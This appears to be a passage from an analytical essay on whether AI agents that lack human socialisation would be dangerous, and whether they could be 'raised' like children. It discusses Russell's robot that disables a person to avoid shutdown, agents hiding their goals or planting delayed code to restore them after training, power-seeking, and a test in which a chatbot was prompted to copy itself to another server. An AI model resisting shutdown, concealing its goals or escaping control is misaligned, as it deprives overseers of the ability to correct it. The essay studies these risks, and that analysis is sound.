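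This version strengthens the argument about AI in one respect, because an agent trained from nothing lacks both parts, and an upbringing alone might not make it safe. But the second premise, that nothing else in the agent would restrain it, is still unsettled.

### Why a deprived child is a poor model of an unsocialised AI

The Romanian children are an imperfect guide to how an AI without socialisation would behave, because they kept their social instincts. Overfamiliarity with strangers was among their most lasting problems, and it looks more like an unguided wish for company than indifference to people. An AI without such instincts could be far less concerned about people than any of these children were. The children also kept human drives towards aggression and dominance, which an AI might lack, so the comparison could either understate or overstate the risk from AI.

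The children also suffered more than a lack of company. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues describe insufficient food and extremely poor hygiene in the institutions, and cite estimates that infections killed 40 per cent of the children each winter. The survivors may have been unusually resilient. Even so, *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* reports that adults adopted from Romanian orphanages had abnormal brain structure, which partly explained their lower IQs and attention problems. An AI that has never had human company has not gone hungry or lost any ability through hunger.

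Early deprivation may even impair the learning that socialisation depends on. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* draws on the Bucharest trial to link early deprivation to poorer associative learning, the ability to learn which events go together. A child with that difficulty may learn less from praise and punishment even after moving to a good home. By contrast, an agent trained by reinforcement learning can be very good at learning from reward.

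## Whether a mind without human social drives would be dangerous or harmless

An agent trained from scratch would lack sympathy and shame, but it would also lack the drives that lead people to compete for status, envy rivals or take revenge. Several scientists have concluded that it would therefore have no motive to hurt anyone. If they are right, premise 3 gives little cause for worry, because harming people would almost never serve such an agent's goals.

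### The case that it would be harmless

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that intelligence helps an animal reach its goals but does not supply them. Natural selection supplied the instinct to survive, and among our primate ancestors intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others. AI systems have no such history, so intelligence and the drive to dominate need not go together in a machine. Zador and LeCun gave the example of Asian elephants. The females live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Both sexes are highly intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference.

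The psychologist Steven Pinker argued along the same lines in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and piling up resources, because natural selection is a competition. A designed mind, he suggested, might instead resemble the shmoos of an old comic strip, clever creatures that cook themselves for people to eat.

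Pat Hayes, an AI researcher at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, took a similar view in his replies to Kruel. He saw no reason for a manufactured system to have any emotional stance towards people, friendly or unfriendly. He pictured it as an unworldly scholar who answers people's questions and otherwise wants only peace to think. Hayes put the probability of human extinction from badly done AI at zero. Kruel published Hayes's answers alongside those of the roboticist Brandon Rohrer, who said less than 1 per cent, and the computer scientist Tim Finin, who said 1 in 1,000.

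Hayes's scholar could be dangerous even though it bears nobody ill will, just as the traffic program ran over pedestrians without any hostility towards them. As some of Kruel's readers noticed, a machine whose only goal is to think can benefit from more computers and has a reason to stop anyone who interrupts it.

A newer version of the argument compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026) argues that AI systems would become selfish only if people let them evolve through blind natural selection. At present, he says, developers decide which systems to keep, and they favour cooperative and obedient ones. He was answering Dan Hendrycks, who thinks that the race between developers already amounts to natural selection. Whether developers' choices produce friendly systems depends largely on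 what they select for. A company that keeps whichever trading program earns the most isn't selecting for friendliness. Where developers do select for friendliness, human judgement shapes the agent's dispositions, so domestication could be a substitute for upbringing. The argument therefore challenges premise 2 more than premise 3.

An agent that felt no envy, humiliation or tribal hatred would not attack people out of those feelings, which motivate a good deal of human cruelty. This partly supports the case for harmlessness, but the agent might still harm people because doing so was useful.

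### A robot that fetches coffee

In a public exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun with a toy mathematical model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in the model might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human will switch the robot off. Russell had not given the robot any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

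LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived, and that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of its objective. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they retaliate.

A small extension of Russell's model shows how much each answer achieves. Let *q* be the probability that someone switches the robot off for good before it starts work, and *N* the number of coffees it would otherwise deliver. Let *r* be the probability that disabling the person leads others to stop the robot at once. Finally, let *h* be the cost that the robot's objective assigns to hurting someone, measured in coffees. Leaving the person alone gives the robot (1 − *q*) × *N* coffees on average. Disabling the person is worth (1 − *r*) × *N* − *h*. The robot therefore attacks only if

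(*q* − *r*) × *N* > *h*.

The figures in the table are invented, with *q* at 1 per cent throughout.

| Robot | *N* | *r* | *h* | (*q* − *r*) × *N* | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's original | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | Yes |
| With a safeguard | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.01 | No |
| With the same safeguard and a long career | 10,000 | 0 | 10 | 100 | Yes |
| With a long career, no safeguard and likely retaliation | 10,000 | 5% | 0 | −400 | No |

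LeCun's safeguard works for the robot with one errand but not for the one with 10,000 coffees to fetch, because their combined value outweighs a fixed penalty. Thorstad calls this kind of failure "rapid swamping". The threat of retaliation deters the robot however many coffees are at stake, but only while *r* is larger than *q*, so it would not deter a robot that could attack without much risk.

LeCun cited Facebook's decision several years earlier to stop maximising clicks as an example of how designers can change an objective when problems appear. Russell took the same example as proof of his own point, since a large company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were partly right, because Facebook did make the mistake, but it could correct it because its software could not resist the change.

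Pinker had a different answer to examples such as an AI that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level. He objected that a system clever enough to be dangerous would understand what its instructions meant, and that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. But he also argued in the same essay that being smart is not the same as wanting something. An AI could therefore understand that the engineers wanted the town kept dry and still not care.

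### What the robot needs before it is dangerous

The coffee robot example is a good answer to the claim that harm requires a hostile drive. It is much weaker as a prediction about real machines, because it depends on the robot having a particular kind of goal.

To be dangerous, the robot must have a goal that reaches far into the future, because a modest safeguard is enough when only one coffee is at stake. The goal must also be wide in scope. A robot meant to supply coffee to one office gains nothing from controlling a continent, but one meant to maximise the world's coffee might. Finally, the robot must have little to lose by harming people, either because its objective doesn't include their welfare or because they can't retaliate.

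Thorstad's objection that agents need not pursue everything useful to them is stronger against fears of catastrophe than against Russell's example of a robot that disables one person. The feared catastrophe would require many agents to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. To go that far, an agent must care very little about disempowering people, or value its goal so highly that it accepts the loss. An unsocialised agent might well not care about people at all, but its goals may not be large enough to bring it into conflict with them.

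Arguments from instrumental reasons can predict some of an agent's choices but not others, as a calculation with randomly chosen goals shows. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and an agent is equally likely to rank them in any order. It can either go straight to C or keep open a choice between A and B. Its favourite is A or B two times out of three, so most goals favour keeping the choice open. But if the agent must choose between A and B directly, it is equally likely to prefer either, so the argument gives no prediction. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves more generally that no measure of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options. The calculation also treats goals as random because an observer doesn't know what they are. Developers don't choose goals at random, so they might do much better than the calculation suggests,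 or worse if they reward ambitious long-term plans.

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton expects survival to become a goal anyway. He told Quanta Magazine (*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, 2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve what people asked of it. He had based an earlier remark about AI wanting to survive on a test in which a chatbot's instructions were to pursue its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered. The instructions also spelled out how it might copy itself to another server, so the test's design made the chatbot close to Russell's robot. The test is evidence that a system will act on such a goal, but not that systems acquire one unprompted.

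LeCun also doubted that an instrumental wish for power would be strong. If it were, he asked, why don't orangutans and other solitary animals try to dominate each other? But an orangutan that lives mostly alone has little to gain from dominating its neighbours and can't plan a way to gain more, so its behaviour is weak evidence about an agent that can make such plans.

### Socialised humans as the standard

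The economist Bryan Caplan compared AIs with people in 2016, after Yudkowsky asked him which steps in the case for worrying about unfriendly AI he rejected. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and that an AI need not hate people to hurt them. But he thought this was a flimsy reason to worry, because he could not name any species that is automatically nice, and humans certainly aren't. He disagreed mainly about speed, as he saw no reason to expect AI to become far more capable than people in a short time.

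Caplan found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerously un-nice, but only because governments would deliberately build them that way. That scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. One of his readers pointed out that if an AI can hurt people without hating them, as Caplan had agreed, then developers could build a dangerous one by accident, even without a malevolent government.

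The people who carried out the Holocaust and the 1994 genocide in Rwanda had grown up in families and communities, and their leaders appealed to loyalty to a nation or an ethnic group. An agent with no loyalties would be harder to recruit in that way, but it would also lack the sympathy that led some people to hide the victims.

Socialised people also do great harm without hatred. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that factory farming is legal and common although many animals can suffer, and that many consumers are willing to pay only a little to prevent that suffering. This is probably the closest human parallel to an indifferent AI. Farmers and shoppers had ordinary upbringings and bear chickens no ill will, but their upbringing mainly restrains how they treat other people.

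Another of Caplan's readers suggested that people are nice within groups because they depend on one another and because their groups compete with other groups. On this view, an AI that did not depend on people would lack these reasons to be nice to them, however well its developers had brought it up.

An agent could therefore behave no worse than humans have and still be very dangerous. It could also do more harm than humans have. Genocide requires thousands of participants, some of whom may refuse, desert or warn the victims, but someone who controls a program that can run in a million copies does not need to persuade a million people to take part.

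### Uploaded people

Whole brain emulation, which copies a particular person's brain into software, offers a clearer comparison. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) contrasts it with two other routes to human-level AI. Programmers could design a system from scratch, or borrow some principles from the brain without copying any particular person's.

Eth sketches the expected safety of these systems as a J-shaped curve against their similarity to the brain. Safety falls at first because a brain-like system is messier than a designed one and harder to align with chosen values. It rises again as systems get close to a faithful copy, which would have compassion and other human values. The curve is based on his reasoning rather than on measurements. It suggests that a machine with a few human features could be less safe than one with none, if it has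 the brain's messiness but lacks compassion.

Eth gives two practical reasons for trusting an emulation more than a designed system: psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about detecting antisocial tendencies in people, and brains tolerate small faults. He also argues that the first emulation would be unlikely to take over the world, because seven billion minds of human-level intelligence already existed and none had done so.

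That last argument is as much about premise 4 as about character. None of those seven billion people could think much faster than the rest, so rivals of similar ability may be what has kept ruthless people from seizing the world. Eth cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think 1,000 times as fast as biological humans. At that speed, an emulation would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

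Emulations might also gradually lose their human qualities. In Hanson's scenario, market competition leads owners to copy and adjust whichever emulations are most profitable. Eth accepts that this pressure could outweigh any wish to upload especially ethical people. Participants at a workshop held by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, discussed similar dangers. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports that the foundation's founder, Randal Koene, raised the possibility that a single bad actor could upload himself and gain overwhelming power. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, worried that emulations might give up some of their humanity if doing so brought an advantage.

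Eth's ranking conflicts with the case for harmlessness. An upload has compassion, but also the drives that Zador, LeCun and Pinker blame for human violence. A designed mind without those drives should be safer than an upload if the drives are the main danger, but less safe if the main danger is indifference combined with ambitious goals. Eth takes the second view, mostly because he thinks it extremely hard to specify values such as fairness in a designed system. An upload's compassion should protect people better than human compassion protects chickens in factory farms, since the upload would probably still count people as its own kind.

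### Law, trade and equals

In the coffee formula, retaliation could restrain even a robot that gave people no weight. Law and rivals might also restrain real agents, which is why one of Demski's conditions for catastrophe was that the AI be alone. Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse AI*, quotes a short version of the idea: an AI that wants anything will face rewards and punishments, including punishments from people.

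Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has defended this position at length. An AI of roughly human ability might want only to make paperclips. If it steals or kills, people may shut it down, and then it can't make any more. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can buy paperclips instead. Barnett thinks well-designed laws would give most agents with alien goals a reason to cooperate. He makes an exception for agents whose goals are themselves destructive, such as one that values stealing for its own sake, but expects them to be rare.

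Salib and Goldstein model the problem as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. The numbers stand for how well each side does.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and it can arise even if neither side is hostile.

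Giving AIs a right not to be shut down may not help. In the model, if humans keep control of peaceful AIs, the two sides' payoffs total 5,000, and the law could transfer some of this to the AIs. The AIs must get more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. A split of 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for humans meets both conditions, but no split would if the total were 3,999. Humans might also withdraw the right later, and AIs that expected this would have a reason to attack first.

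Salib and Goldstein prefer to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Trade creates new wealth, so one side can gain without the other losing. Suppose each side expects to gain 100 a year from trading with the other. Attacking a peaceful partner brings an extra 2,000 at once but ends the trade, so it leaves the attacker better off only if the trade would have lasted less than twenty years. Even if the trade would last longer, each side must trust the other not to strike first, because fighting back is still the best response to an attack.

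This arrangement depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could go on trading even with AIs that were better at everything. Suppose an AI earns 1,000 an hour designing drugs and could inspect buildings twice as fast as a person. Each hour of inspecting would cost it 1,000 in lost drug work, so it gains by hiring a slower human. The example assumes the AI's time is scarce. If its owner can run another copy for less than a human inspector needs to live on, the person loses the job. AIs may also come to find trade less attractive than taking the land and energy that people use.

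Barnett's critics also doubt that the law would catch every profitable crime. One of them imagined an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a disease, with a 40 per cent chance of being caught. If it would lose everything when caught, its wealth would average 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times the original amount, so an AI that cared only about the average would go ahead. The disease would also threaten AIs less than people, because AIs don't get ill. Barnett answered that a pandemic would damage the economy and provoke a fierce response while humans still controlled most of the physical world.

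Barnett expects people to still be safe later, once they have little influence, because AIs will then have little to gain by removing them. He compares this to hunter-gatherers, who pose no threat to most people's plans today. But people have often harmed wild animals that posed no threat, by clearing the forests where they lived. Barnett replies that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements. He also thinks AIs might protect weaker agents because each of them could one day be weaker than a newer model. Both protections are possible, but agreements would protect people only if AIs still saw some advantage in them, and a practice of protecting weaker agents would cover people only if AIs grouped them with outdated AIs.

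Having many equally capable AIs raises a similar difficulty. LeCun proposed building machines solely to neutralise dangerous ones, and argued that a specialist would always beat a general-purpose opponent with similar computing power. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the debate, understood Russell to fear that these guardians would be armed and could also have badly chosen goals. Without guardians, rival AIs would have good reason to stop any one of them from robbing the others, but less reason to stop it from robbing people. If they could cooperate, they might agree to share the proceeds.

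## Whether a machine could be brought up as a child is

If an agent is dangerous because it lacks socialisation, the obvious remedy is to socialise it. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed educating a machine, though to make it intelligent rather than well behaved. As *Formal Raising* (2026) recounts, he traced an adult mind to its initial state, its education and its other experience. He suggested building a child-like program and teaching it, rather than programming an adult mind directly. He thought that rewards and punishments would be only part of the teaching, and that the teacher might not understand what was happening inside the machine.

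The builders of a machine have to design its initial state, which human parents don't have to do for a child. Most of the disagreement about raising machines is over what the machine's initial state would have to contain.

### Adopting people's goals because it is easier

In replies to readers of his interview, Demski described how an upbringing might work. Suppose an agent can change its own goals, and people withhold what it wants whenever it misbehaves. The agent could keep its original goals and work out in each case what people want and what they will punish. That takes effort, and when the agent gets it wrong, it doesn't get what it wants. It might get what it wants more often by making its goals more like people's.

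The mechanism depends on three conditions, which Demski called significant assumptions:

- The agent's design must allow social pressure to change its goals. Demski had told Kruel, who published the interview as Xixidu, that designers will usually want a self-modifying system's goals to stay fixed.
- Keeping track of people's goals and likely punishments must be hard for the young agent.
- The agent must not be advanced enough to hide its feelings during its upbringing.

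To see why the second condition matters, suppose people allow an agent ten hours of computing time a day for its own project and take some away when it misbehaves. The agent can either predict what people will punish or adopt their objections as its own.

| Hours a day for the agent's project | Weak agent | Capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 10 | 10 |
| Spent working out what people will punish | −3 | −0.1 |
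| Lost to punishment | −2 | 0 |
| Gained by misbehaving unnoticed | +1 | +4 |
| Total if it tracks people's reactions | 6 | 13.9 |
| Total if it adopts people's objections | 10 | 10 |

An agent does better by adopting people's objections while it is weak, but once it is capable it does better by tracking their reactions. Its goals therefore have to change early. An agent that has thoroughly adopted people's objections will judge its later options by its new goals, and Bostrom's reasoning about final goals gives it a reason to keep them. If an agent becomes capable with its old goals intact, the same reasoning gives it no reason to change them.

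Demski's readers objected that the agent has to infer people's goals and is likely to misread them, because of the same limited ability that makes tracking hard. They also said that people may not fully understand their own goals.

The agent could also plant a delayed change in its code that would restore its original goals once people could no longer punish it. In the example, its project would get 10 hours a day while the agent was weak and 13.9 hours a day later, which is better for the project than a permanent change. Only an agent that could foresee becoming more powerful would do this, so limited ability is a safeguard. But the agent would have to be too limited to plan the delayed change and still able to understand and rewrite its own goals.

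Another objection was that social pressure might teach an agent to be good only to those who can exert it. For example, two ruthless agents might pool their resources in a single agent that pursued a mixture of their goals. Its two halves could trust each other completely, and each would have changed its goals under pressure from the other. But the combined agent could still be ruthless towards anyone too weak to demand the same concession, which might eventually include people.

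Developers today usually train a system rather than wait for it to edit its own goals. Reinforcement learning changes an agent whether or not the change suits its existing goals, so the agent doesn't need to choose socialisation. The training may still not teach it to care about people, because an agent that cares about people and one that only knows what its raters notice can earn the same reward.

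### The Detached Lever Fallacy

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* rejected the idea of raising a friendly AI. The title comes from a science-fiction story in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. The captain pries a lever off its bridge and takes it to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it controlled.

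Yudkowsky thought that a kind upbringing was a lever of this sort. His argument has five steps:

1. Upbringing is visible and varies from child to child. The inborn machinery that responds to it is hidden and much the same in everyone, so people overlook it and give upbringing all the credit.
2. A conditional response takes more design than an unconditional one. An animal that always has thick fur needs only the means to grow it. An animal that grows thick fur in cold weather also needs a way to sense the cold and a connection between that sense and its fur.
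3. Children respond to upbringing conditionally. Evolution gave them a tendency to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred, along with everything else they need to absorb a culture. A lizard sent to college would absorb nothing.
4. An AI has such machinery only if its design provides it. A program that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible will still want that after a childhood with loving parents.
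5. It is easier to program a machine to be kind whatever happens than to program it to become kind when people treat it kindly. Builders who can't do the first certainly can't do the second, so upbringing is not a shortcut.

To support the third step, Yudkowsky pointed out that children do more than copy what is around them. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of languages create a new one with a proper grammar. Soviet schools and posters failed to produce selfless workers, which he took as a sign that no known childhood makes humans selfless in that way. The two patients with early brain damage also fit his argument, since stable homes did not give them normal moral reasoning.

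He thought copying the human response would be a mistake in any case. Children test limits by breaking rules to see what happens, but a machine could simply ask.

### Whether the argument applies to machines that learn

The essay was aimed mainly at programs that people write by hand. One example is a database stating that an apple is a fruit. The word "apple" brings many things to mind for a human reader, but in the program it is only a label linked to other labels. Yudkowsky also asked whether programmers would really write, line by line, the code that would make a mistreated AI resent them.

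Modern AI systems get most of their structure from data. An image classifier, for example, learns to recognise an apple by training on many labelled photographs, without anyone writing the code for it. Experience can therefore create new mechanisms in a system as well as trigger existing ones, so an AI does not need to have every response to its upbringing built in from the start.

This also weakens the step about conditional responses. One reader of the essay observed that a design that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply any two except 6 and 13. Similarly, a general learner may respond to all sorts of treatment without a separate mechanism for each. Unconditional kindness may be harder to build into such a system, because nobody knows how to write it down and developers can only train for it.

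Yudkowsky accepted that a grown AI would depend on its environment, but added that how it did so would depend on how its builders had designed the young AI. This part of the argument still holds, because two learners can take different lessons from the same experience. A child scolded for hitting a sister will usually realise that hitting a cousin is wrong too. A machine scolded the same way might learn only not to hit sisters, or not to hit anyone while a parent is in the room. Parents can leave a lot unsaid because their children already tend to generalise as they do.

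A learner can also miss a lesson completely. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proves this for an agent that learns only from its own reward. If neither the reward nor anything else the agent learns from depends on what happens to other people, then relabelling the outcomes, so that what counted as harming someone counts as helping them, changes neither the agent's reward nor its starting point. Every step of its learning is therefore the same, and it ends up behaving the same way. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, but it makes the paperclip example precise. Loving parents can't teach an agent to care through events that don't affect its learning. The theorem does not apply if the agent's reward depends on people's judgements, or if the agent learns from accounts of how actions affect people, as a language model does in pretraining.

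Developers who train a system on data also cannot be sure that it has no resentment, whereas Yudkowsky's programmers could at least know that they had not written any code for it. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses the "alien drives" that can emerge when developers grow a system instead of crafting it.

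### Learning from approval

The most direct way to build something like Demski's mechanism is to make people's approval one of an agent's goals. The agent would read faces, voices and gestures, and become less likely to repeat anything people disliked. Anja Austermann and Seiji Yamada tried a small version with a robot that learned to recognise approval and disapproval from speech, tone of voice and touch. Human infants also respond to approval long before they can follow a moral argument. With this method, developers would not have to write a complete list of values.

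An agent that wants to avoid disapproval might avoid people, or silence anyone who complains. It could instead judge each act by how a large imagined audience would react, even when nobody is watching. But it would still have to learn those reactions from somebody. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from the young people who talked to it. The philosopher Regina Rini recalls in *Raising good robots* that internet trolls taught it within hours to praise photographs of Hitler.

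Children are also too small to do much damage when they make their first mistakes. A robot that can flip a car cannot safely learn from people's reactions not to flip cars. Its builders would have to rule out some actions from the start or train it first in a simulation.

Tay learned from bad teachers, but it is not obvious who an AI's parents are. In his book *Raising AI*, the computer scientist De Kai argues that they are the public, because AI copies people as children copy their parents. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of the book, objects that children copy classmates and neighbours too. Parents also control a child's early environment and take responsibility for the child, a role that fits the engineers who train a system much better than the people who use it.

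### Treating machines like teenagers

Rini's own proposal applies to machines that can already reason about right and wrong. She doubts that people could safely leave such machines to discover morality for themselves. A robot might protect sofas as carefully as babies and give reasons that no human could follow. People could not tell whether its morality was better than theirs or much worse, and would probably switch it off.

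She also sees a problem with training robots to share human values permanently. A thoughtful robot might one day ask why its values suit human nature instead of its own. The honest answer would be that this was safe and useful for humans, and the robot might see that as oppression.

Rini therefore suggests treating intelligent machines as good parents treat teenagers. The machines would start with human norms, and people would keep arguing with them about what is right. Rini thinks people should accept that the machines' morality will gradually diverge from their own, so long as the machines can give *intelligible reasons*, which a person can see as morally motivating even without agreeing with them. People should step in only to prevent obvious and immediate harm.

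This is a reasonable way to treat a teenager, who has ordinary human abilities and lives among people who can respond to bad behaviour. It would be risky with a highly capable agent, whose plan might look harmless until it was too late to stop. The agent might also be very good at giving intelligible reasons for things it wanted to do anyway. Rini is more concerned with what people would owe such machines than with how to control them. Her worry about resentment assumes that a robot trained to think like a human would react to oppression as a human would. If Yudkowsky is right about hidden machinery, the robot might understand oppression without resenting it.

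### Starting the lessons earlier

Developers usually give a language model most of its abilities first and train it to behave well afterwards. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, compares this to civilising an adult raised by wolves, except that the model already has vast knowledge. Minai would instead teach values in stages, each suited to what the agent can understand and do at the time, in the way that people house-train a puppy before its behaviour becomes complicated and children learn to control tantrums before they face adult decisions. The aim is that by the time the agent is capable, it will find violating its values mentally intolerable.

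Minai expects *bounded alignment* rather than perfect results, meaning that almost everyone the agent affects finds its behaviour acceptable almost all the time. People expect about the same from a well-behaved human or a trained animal. Even deep values might fail under stress or bad influence, as they do in people. A person's rare lapses usually do limited damage, but a single lapse by a highly capable agent could be catastrophic.

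Minai accepts part of Yudkowsky's argument and plans to give agents innate traits that make them teachable, but leaves open which innate values would be useful and how to build them. Minai also expects any generally intelligent agent to need a drive for self-preservation, which would lead to other drives such as dominance-seeking. If developers copied those drives but not human compassion, the agent would be near the bottom of Eth's J-shaped safety curve.

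*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving language models an early moral education by rewriting their training text. Everything the model read would appear as the experience of a single "I", who might say that today's book is *Moby-Dick*. The "I" would also be a pupil, friend or relative in scripted conversations. In one example, a grandfather explains that kindness to others brings kindness in return, and the "I" agrees. The material would get harder over time, from simple definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption and then dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. Aydin and colleagues hope that a model that learned its values and skills together could not easily lose one without the other.

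The plan would involve rewriting an enormous amount of text, so Aydin and colleagues suggest having existing models do it. Users can trick those models into behaving badly, but nobody would be trying to do so while the models wrote lessons. This deals with deliberate attacks, but faults in the teacher's own values could still end up in the lessons. Companies may also prefer a neutral model that they can adapt to many products over one with firm values. Aydin and colleagues offer the plan as an idea to consider and report no experiments.

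A scripted childhood also lacks the consequences of a real one. The grandfather says the same thing whatever the model does, so the model can never lose his trust by lying to him. The model learns from a story about someone else's upbringing, so the plan is an improved form of learning from culture. The story could still shape the model's dispositions if reading can do that at all.

### Growing up in a simulated society

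A simulation could supply the missing consequences. An agent could lie to simulated neighbours, lose their trust and try again without hurting any real person. It could live through many childhoods in the time a human takes to live through one. Brennan and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of this idea, a model in which agents learn which conduct their environment rewards. Other researchers have simulated groups of agents that punish one another for breaking taboos, and the results suggest that even pointless taboos can help agents learn to follow and enforce rules.

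Minai describes a related method from Mazeika and colleagues, who measured the values implicit in language models' choices. They found that larger models had more coherent values and some models valued themselves above humans. They proposed retraining models towards the values of a simulated community of citizens. Minai objects that their tests would miss any value the researchers had not thought to look for. The method would also fail on an agent that kept learning outside human control.

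An agent can learn from a simulated society only what the designers put into it, and real social life is much more complicated. If the other members are AIs, the agent may learn to treat AIs well and learn nothing about people, like the two ruthless agents who came to trust only each other. Demski expected real-world experience to counter this. He told Xixidu that by the time the first human-level system was five years old, different versions of it would probably be at work in many places. They would cooperate with humankind more than with each other, because they would have had different experiences and acquired different goals.

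### Ted Chiang's digital children

Ted Chiang's story *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* imagines a much fuller upbringing, in which human caretakers raise digital creatures called digients from birth to adolescence. The digients play and learn with people in a virtual world, and a robot suit lets them play in the physical one. In *Raising an AI Teenager*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson contrasts this upbringing with the way engineers train AI, which reminds her of an old-fashioned schoolroom where the teacher asks questions and punishes wrong answers.

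Ana, one of the caretakers, concludes that the common sense people gain from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to teach, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible." This now seems too strong a claim about ability, since language models have gained much practical competence without anyone raising them. It might still be true of character. If so, a developer that took twenty years to raise an agent would fall far behind competitors that trained theirs in months. The developer could then make as many copies of one well-raised agent as it liked, but every copy would share any flaw in the original's character.

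The digients' upbringing also depends on a society that can disappear. People leave the platform where the digients live for a replacement that cannot run the digients' code, so the digients lose most of their social world.

Stinson suggests that people who have raised an AI well might do better to trust it than to control it. A well-raised AI could make its own decisions and might deserve the right to. But Chiang's story assumes the point Yudkowsky disputes. Ana believes that a digient raised this way would have had hopes and disappointments, and would know how it feels to tell a lie and to hear one. A creature with those feelings already has much of what lets children respond to their parents. The story makes a good case for raising such a creature with care, but it doesn't explain how to build one. In real life, Ana would also have trouble telling a digient that had these feelings from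 one that had only learned to talk about them.

### Building care in

At a conference in August 2025, Hinton proposed building "maternal instincts" directly into AI (Rogelberg 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He thought most caring AIs would not want to remove the instinct, because they would not want people to die. This is an optimistic use of Bostrom's point that agents have a reason to protect their final goals.

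Under Hinton's proposal, an AI would care about people however they treated it, so the proposal avoids the objection that upbringing is only a way to influence an AI. But nobody knows how to build that care. Balogh reports that when someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really".

LeCun replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own plan. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes him as saying that AI systems should be able to act only to complete the objectives people give them, within built-in guardrails. The two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, and he would add many simpler ones, such as not running people over. He compared them to the instincts of animals and humans. The two plans differ more than LeCun suggested, because a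 mother's care for her baby, which is Hinton's model, does not involve submission. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that Hinton does not think people can keep more intelligent machines subservient for ever.

For the same reason, some critics dislike the comparison even as an ideal. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called it "the wrong way to frame it" and wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's concern that powerful AI might spoil people and make them passive. Good parents help a child become independent, so an AI that did everything for people would be a bad mother even if it never hurt anyone.

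Balogh thinks that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, and tests this in a tiny simulated world. A "child" network earns rewards for its own task, but people sometimes ask it for water, and it must respond within two steps. The water may be poisoned, and the child can replace it if so. Balogh supplies a fixed definition of harm, which scores no harm as 1, failing to help in time as 0.2 and poisoning someone as 0. The table shows the child's options when someone has asked for water, two steps remain and the water is poisoned. The last column gives the lowest score the child can get if it chooses well afterwards.

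| Action | Score for the action itself | Score the child can still guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Give the water | 0 | 0 |
| Do a fast version of its own task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do its own task | 1 | 0.2 |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |

Doing its own task would leave the child too little time to replace the water and deliver it, even though that choice looks harmless. A veto blocks any action that scores below 0.5 in the last column, so the child must replace the water.

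During the upbringing, a "mother" network stops the child's harmful choices and acts in its place, and the child learns to reproduce the mother's judgements. Balogh at first trained the mother only on situations that the child's current behaviour produced. Its error was tiny in those situations but 13 to 27 per cent across all possible situations and actions. This difference disappeared once the mother also learned to judge actions the child had not chosen. A parent who corrects only what a child actually does could leave similar gaps.

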